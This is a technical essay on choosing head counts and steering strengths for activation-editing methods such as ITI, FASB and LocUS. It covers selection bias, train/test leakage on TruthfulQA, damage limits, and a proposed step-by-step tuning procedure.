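The best strength for ITI's usual direction was 15 in this sweep and 20 when Li and colleagues fitted on half of the questions. Less noisy directions may explain the difference, but these data aren't enough to confirm that the optimum moved. Over five runs of the second protocol, ITI's True×Info had a standard deviation of about 5 points, while the unedited model's score hardly varied. The variation must come from which questions were used to choose the heads and directions. It is about three times as large as the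 error from scoring only 817 questions, so a result from one random split is weak evidence for a difference of a few points.

Two features of the data could also make a split less clean than it looks.

- *Inference-Time Intervention* describes splitting question-and-answer pairs at random to train and rank the probes. A question has about seven answers, and several of the true ones often paraphrase each other. If paraphrases land on both sides of the split, a probe can score well by recognising wording.
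- Some questions are near copies of others. The weather category asks where it never stops snowing, where it never stops raining, and where it rains all the time, and the right answer each time is that no such place exists. A random split puts some of these questions in the fitting half and the rest in the test half.

Splitting by question fixes the first problem. Keeping whole categories together would mostly fix the second, and TruthfulQA has 38 of them.

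### Why the best of many settings looks better than it is

Each measured score is the true quality of a setting plus some luck, and picking the highest score favours settings that were lucky. If m settings are all equally good, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by about

$$c_m \cdot \mathrm{SE} \cdot \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Here c is the expected maximum of m independent draws from a standard normal distribution (1.16 for 5 settings, 1.98 for 26 and 2.52 for 104), and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two settings. The errors are correlated because all settings answer the same questions. A correlation of 0.75 corresponds to two settings that get different verdicts on about one question in eight. With that value and a true score of 43%, the winner looks too good by this many points:

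| Settings compared | 41 questions | 82 questions | 409 questions | 817 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 26 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 104 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

These are close to worst cases, since real settings differ in quality and a clearly better one depends less on luck to score highest. The bias disappears if researchers score the chosen setting again on new questions. It matters when the results table reports the same score that was used to choose the setting.

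To tune FASB on six multiple-choice tasks, Cheng and colleagues tried 26 strengths (0 to 250 in steps of 10) and four thresholds, or 104 settings per task. They name a validation set for ranking the heads but no separate questions for choosing strength and threshold. On TruthfulQA, their sweeps of strength and threshold each contain a row that matches the headline result on all five scores to the second decimal place. The sweeps therefore ran on the same questions as the headline result, and they probably chose the setting on those questions too.

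The 104-setting grid also includes a strength of 0, which leaves the model unedited, so if the search used the test questions, its best score could never fall below the baseline. FASB beats the baseline on all six tasks, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Unedited (%) | FASB (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | 60.2 | 93.5 | 33.3 |
| COPA | 64.4 | 90.0 | 25.6 |
| NLI | 63.5 | 80.0 | 16.5 |
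| Winogrande | 50.2 | 54.1 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 60.2 | 62.4 | 2.2 |
| SST2 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 0.6 |

With 500 test questions and scores near 60%, luck alone would give the best of 104 equally good settings a lead of nearly 3 points. The first three gains are much too large for luck alone to explain, though they may come from the way FASB scores prewritten answers. Luck could explain all of the gains on MMLU and SST2 and most of the gain on Winogrande.

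Selection matters less for FASB's TruthfulQA result. The search covered five strengths and apparently two thresholds, so luck would add 1 to 1.5 points, while FASB led ITI by 4.5. Cheng and colleagues also clearly didn't pick the highest score each time, since they reported every score at one common setting and used 24 heads although True×Info peaked at 18 in their grid.

The same problem can arise when researchers choose what to edit. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) edited single numbers inside one attention head of Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested the model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. They tried every fourth number, 32 in all. The best one raised accuracy from 70.5% to 74.5%, while ITI's edit reached 71.6%. Combining four helpful numbers did better still. If they used the same questions to pick the numbers and to measure accuracy, luck would account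 for about 2 of the 4 points on a 500-question test and less than 1 on a 3,000-question test. Their final method avoids this problem because it ranks numbers by how consistently they differ between good and bad example answers, without using the accuracy after the edit.

### Separate validation questions

Yin and colleagues kept training, validation and test data separate when evaluating LoFiT. For TruthfulQA, they used two-fold cross-validation, with 326 questions for training, 82 for validation and 407 for testing in each fold. For CLUTRR they used 300, 450 and 450 examples, and for MQuAKE 134, 95 and 864.

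Two-fold designs can still leak test data, because the validation questions of one fold are test questions in the other. If researchers choose one setting for both folds, they use up to 164 TruthfulQA questions both to choose the setting and to score it. Choosing the setting separately in each fold, called nested cross-validation, prevents this. The two folds may then have different settings, and comparing them shows how stable the choice is.

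Validation sets of 50 to 100 examples, like LoFiT's 82 and 95, can only separate large differences. When two settings answer the same questions, only the questions on which they disagree affect the gap between them. If they disagree on a share d of n questions, the gap has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

With d = 12%, a real gap must be about 14 points to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant on 50 questions, about 10 points on 100, and about 5 on 409. A small sweep can therefore distinguish a strength that works from one that badly damages the model, but not α = 10 from α = 15.

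For this reason, small sweeps should use few, widely spaced settings, and they need a rule for near-ties. A common rule in statistics is to take the smallest dose whose score is within one standard error of the best. In Zhan and colleagues' sweep of head counts, 30 heads scored 39.8% on MC1 with a standard error of 2.4 points, and ten heads scored 37.6%, so the rule gives ten. In the FASB strength sweep, the best True×Info was 80.6 at α = 60. The rule gives α = 50, which scored 80.1 and had an Info of 92%, compared with 86% at α = 60.

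### Limits on damage

LocUS adds a second safeguard, a limit on damage that a strength must meet before its effect counts. Tallini and colleagues tried ten strengths from 0.25 to 4. Among those that met their limits on perplexity and MMLU on validation data, they took the one with the lowest target score T, since lower was better on all three of their tasks:

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha} T_{\text{val}}(\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{val}}(\alpha)}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{val}}(0)} \le 2, \quad \frac{\mathrm{MMLU}_{\text{val}}(\alpha)}{\mathrm{MMLU}_{\text{val}}(0)} \ge 0.99$$

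They also split the data for measuring damage, which few papers do. They divided MMLU's 14,042 questions into halves within each subject, one for the limit and one for the results table. For perplexity, they split the first 50 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia articles into two halves in the same way. The target data also had separate parts. For the film reviews, for example, they used 1,024 labelled reviews for fitting and 1,000 openings each for validation and testing. The toxicity split is less clear because the appendix gives two different sizes for its validation and test sets.

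LocUS scores each head by how easily its output can be reconstructed from the task's words, and keeps every head that scores more than two standard deviations above the average. This rule selected 32 to 49 heads in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and 166 to 186 of the 6,080 heads in a model with 67 billion. Because LocUS doesn't tune the head count or use the edited model's behaviour to select heads, the count can't overfit the test scores.

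Tallini and colleagues also ran ITI with the same number of heads as LocUS, using the same procedure to choose its strength from the published values of 5 to 30. The table gives test results, with perplexity and MMLU divided by the unedited model's values.

| Task | Model | Target: unedited | Target: ITI | Target: LocUS | MMLU ratio, ITI | Perplexity ratio, LocUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic answers (%) | Mistral-7B | 23.7 | 10.2 | 2.0 | 0.99 | 1.1 |
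| | DeepSeek-7B | 24.1 | 33.2 | 2.6 | 1.00 | 1.3 |
| | Llama-8B | 13.2 | 14.5 | 2.0 | 0.99 | 1.5 |
| Positive reviews (%) | Mistral-7B | 63.0 | 44.4 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.7 |
| | DeepSeek-7B | 65.8 | 20.2 | 0.7 | 0.96 | 1.7 |
| | Llama-8B | 67.5 | 18.5 | 11.9 | 0.95 | 1.6 |
| Sycophancy (0–100) | Mistral-7B | 66.5 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 0.99 | 1.2 |
| | DeepSeek-7B | 57.0 | 37.4 | 14.9 | 1.00 | 1.9 |
| | Llama-8B | 80.9 | 82.1 | 83.8 | 1.00 | 1.2 |

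LocUS had the better target score in eight of the nine rows. ITI made DeepSeek-7B noticeably more toxic than it was without an edit. This could happen because ITI's strengths started at 5, so the procedure couldn't leave the model unedited. Adding a strength of 0 to every grid would prevent this.

ITI also lowered the MMLU score by 4% and 5% on two of the review tasks, well beyond the 1% limit. Sampling error can't explain a 3.5-point drop on about 7,000 questions if the same edit supposedly met the limit on the other half of the exam. Perhaps no ITI strength met the limit for those models, and the researchers reported one anyway. A procedure with limits needs a rule for that case, and the obvious one is to make no edit.

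The perplexity limit matters as much as the grid. If the target keeps improving as strength increases, minimising it pushes the strength towards the limit. LocUS reached 1.9 times the original perplexity on DeepSeek-7B's sycophancy task, and in another case the researchers attribute a weaker result to the limit ruling out the next strength. A limit of twice the original perplexity is generous, because it lets the model give the correct next token half its former probability on average. Someone editing a chat assistant might prefer a limit of 1.25 times.

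The LocUS paper also tests an edit across datasets, which is a stricter check than splitting one dataset. Tallini and colleagues fitted the toxicity edit, including its heads and directions, on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, and tested it on the usual toxicity prompts. Toxic answers still fell by 85% on Mistral-7B, 75% on Llama-8B and 99% on DeepSeek-7B, which wouldn't happen if the edit had only captured features specific to Jigsaw.

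### Tuning halves that overlap

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B away from agreeing with whatever opinion a user states. They added one vector at one layer instead of editing heads, but their way of choosing the strength α applies directly to head edits. Some of their vectors came from role-playing, such as the difference between a model acting as a sceptic and acting as an ordinary assistant.

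Kelkar and colleagues split 300 questions, each asked in both answer orders, into one half for tuning and one for testing, and kept both orders of a question in the same half. For each vector, they tried eight nonzero strengths and chose the one whose result was furthest from the average result of ten random vectors at the same strength. This comparison removes the part of the effect that any vector of that strength would cause. On Qwen, random vectors reduced the measure of sycophancy by 0.76, compared with 1.82 for the sceptic vector.

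They repeated the tuning with five random splits and fixed each strength at the value chosen most often. This makes the choice more stable, but a test question in one split can be a tuning question in another. In their own reconstruction, they found 18 to 22 such questions among the 150 in each test half. Even if the score on these questions were 10 points too high, the overall score would rise by only about 1.5 points. Setting aside one test set before making any splits would avoid the overlap.

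The lack of a damage limit had worse consequences. The researchers could flag a setting as broken, but they did not use the flag when choosing one. For the vector built from a pacifist role on Qwen, the rule selected a strength of 500. At that strength, the model repeated "the truth that is the truth" and gave no usable answer to any of 16 factual claims. Choosing a strength on separate tuning data therefore does not guarantee that it will be usable.

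### Settings copied as defaults

Editing K = 48 heads at strength α = 15 has become a default, for example in IBM's toolkit and in the edited LLaMA-7B on Hugging Face. Copying these settings avoids fitting them to a new test set, but they may not suit a setup with a different model, fitting data, edited tokens or unit of strength.

LocUS's damage limits are a useful check on these defaults. LLaMA-7B passes, with perplexity at 1.4 times the original and a higher MMLU score. Alpaca passes on perplexity. Vicuna narrowly fails, with perplexity at 2.08 times the original. Cross-entropy varied by about 0.08 across repeated ITI runs on LLaMA-7B, so Vicuna could pass or fail on a rerun. Llama-2-7B-Chat clearly fails in the tests by Yin and colleagues, where its MMLU score after ITI was 0.93 times the original.

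Theory suggests that, for small edits, the rise in cross-entropy grows with the square of the strength. If this holds here, Vicuna's strength would need to drop only from 15 to about 14.6 to meet a limit of 2, but to about 8 to meet a limit of 1.25. The square law is rough at these strengths, and the ITI figures use web text where LocUS used Wikipedia, but a few extra measurements would determine the largest allowed strength for any given model.

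IBM's worked example also shows how easily the fitting and test questions can overlap. It fits the probes and directions on 797 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions and holds out 20. With only 20 questions, a score near 43% has a standard error of 11 points. The example then computes multiple-choice scores for the unedited model on all 817. Scoring the edited model in the same loop would test it almost entirely on questions used for fitting, including many of the same answers.

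### TruthfulQA as a target for tuning

TruthfulQA has several scores, and they disagree badly about the best strength. FASB's strength sweep, which ran from 2 to 500, makes this plain.

| Score used to choose α | Best α | True×Info at that α | Info at that α |
|---|---|---|---|
| True×Info | 60 | 80.6 | 85.8 |
| True | 100 | 18.1 | 18.5 |
| MC1 | 100 | 18.1 | 18.5 |
| MC2 | 500 | 5.7 | 6.4 |

At a strength of α = 500, the model had its best MC2 score, 75.5%, but only 6% of its written answers were informative. A multiple-choice score can keep improving after the model stops giving useful answers, so choosing a strength by that score is unsafe without also checking written answers. True×Info is a better measure, but it still doesn't show when evasive answers have replaced false ones.

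The multiple-choice format also contains answer patterns that TurnTrout's decision tree exploited. Unedited models may never have used them, as the benchmark's creators argued, but a search over many strengths keeps whatever raises the score, including a preference for the style of the correct answers. The revised version with two options per question removes much of this risk but makes small sweeps noisier. If a model knows half of the answers and guesses the rest, a two-option test needs twice as many questions as a five-option test to estimate the share it knows with the same precision.

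TruthfulQA's questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them. In that case, a probe could rank heads by how well their activations identify familiar answers. A direction fitted this way might have little effect on questions outside the model's training data.

The benchmark also covers only one aspect of truth-telling, avoiding common misconceptions, as Li and colleagues stress. A strength tuned on trick questions may be too high for ordinary requests, where more of the unedited model's answers are already good and the offset could make them worse.

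### A procedure for choosing K and α

The steps below combine the safeguards above. The numbers suit a model with about 1,000 heads and a benchmark the size of TruthfulQA.

1. **Write down the goal and the limits before running anything.** A workable goal is the share of useful answers minus c times the share of false ones, where c is the harm of a false answer relative to the benefit of a useful one. Reasonable limits are perplexity at most 1.25 times the original, MMLU at least 0.99 of the original, and at most 10% of long replies breaking down.
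2. **Split the questions into three parts.** Use about 40% for fitting, 20% for validation and 40% for testing. Keep all answers to a question together, and keep whole categories together where possible. Split the data for perplexity and MMLU as well.
3. **Find heads and directions on the fitting part only.** Train the probes on some of its questions and rank the heads on the others. Then shuffle the true and false labels and repeat the ranking. The best accuracy after shuffling is what a useless head can reach by luck, and heads at or below it should not receive an offset.
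4. **Choose three head counts in advance,** for example 10, 24 and 48. Finer steps only add chances for luck.
5. **Find the highest safe strength for each head count.** Raise α from zero and record where the edit first breaks a limit. This step needs no benchmark questions, and perplexity over thousands of passages is far more precise than a score on 160 questions.
6. **Compare a few safe strengths on the validation part.** Three strengths for each head count give nine settings. Add the unedited model, a good prompt without an edit, and an edit of randomly chosen heads.
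7. **Take the smallest dose within one standard error of the best score.** If the unedited model is within that range, leave the model alone. Perplexity is a fair way to rank doses with different head counts.
8. **Repeat steps 3 to 7 with several new divisions of the fitting and validation questions.** Leave the test questions out of all of them. If the choice jumps around, the data can't support a precise setting, and the lower dose is safer. Once the choice is settled, refit the heads and directions on the fitting and validation questions together and check the limits again.
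9. **Score the test part once.** Report true, informative, useful and false answers for the edited and unedited models on the same questions, with standard errors, along with the number of settings tried. Anyone who changes the settings after seeing this score needs new test questions.
10. **Start again from step 3 when anything else changes.** A new model, prompt, set of edited tokens or formula for the offset can shift the best strength, even if K and α look the same on paper.
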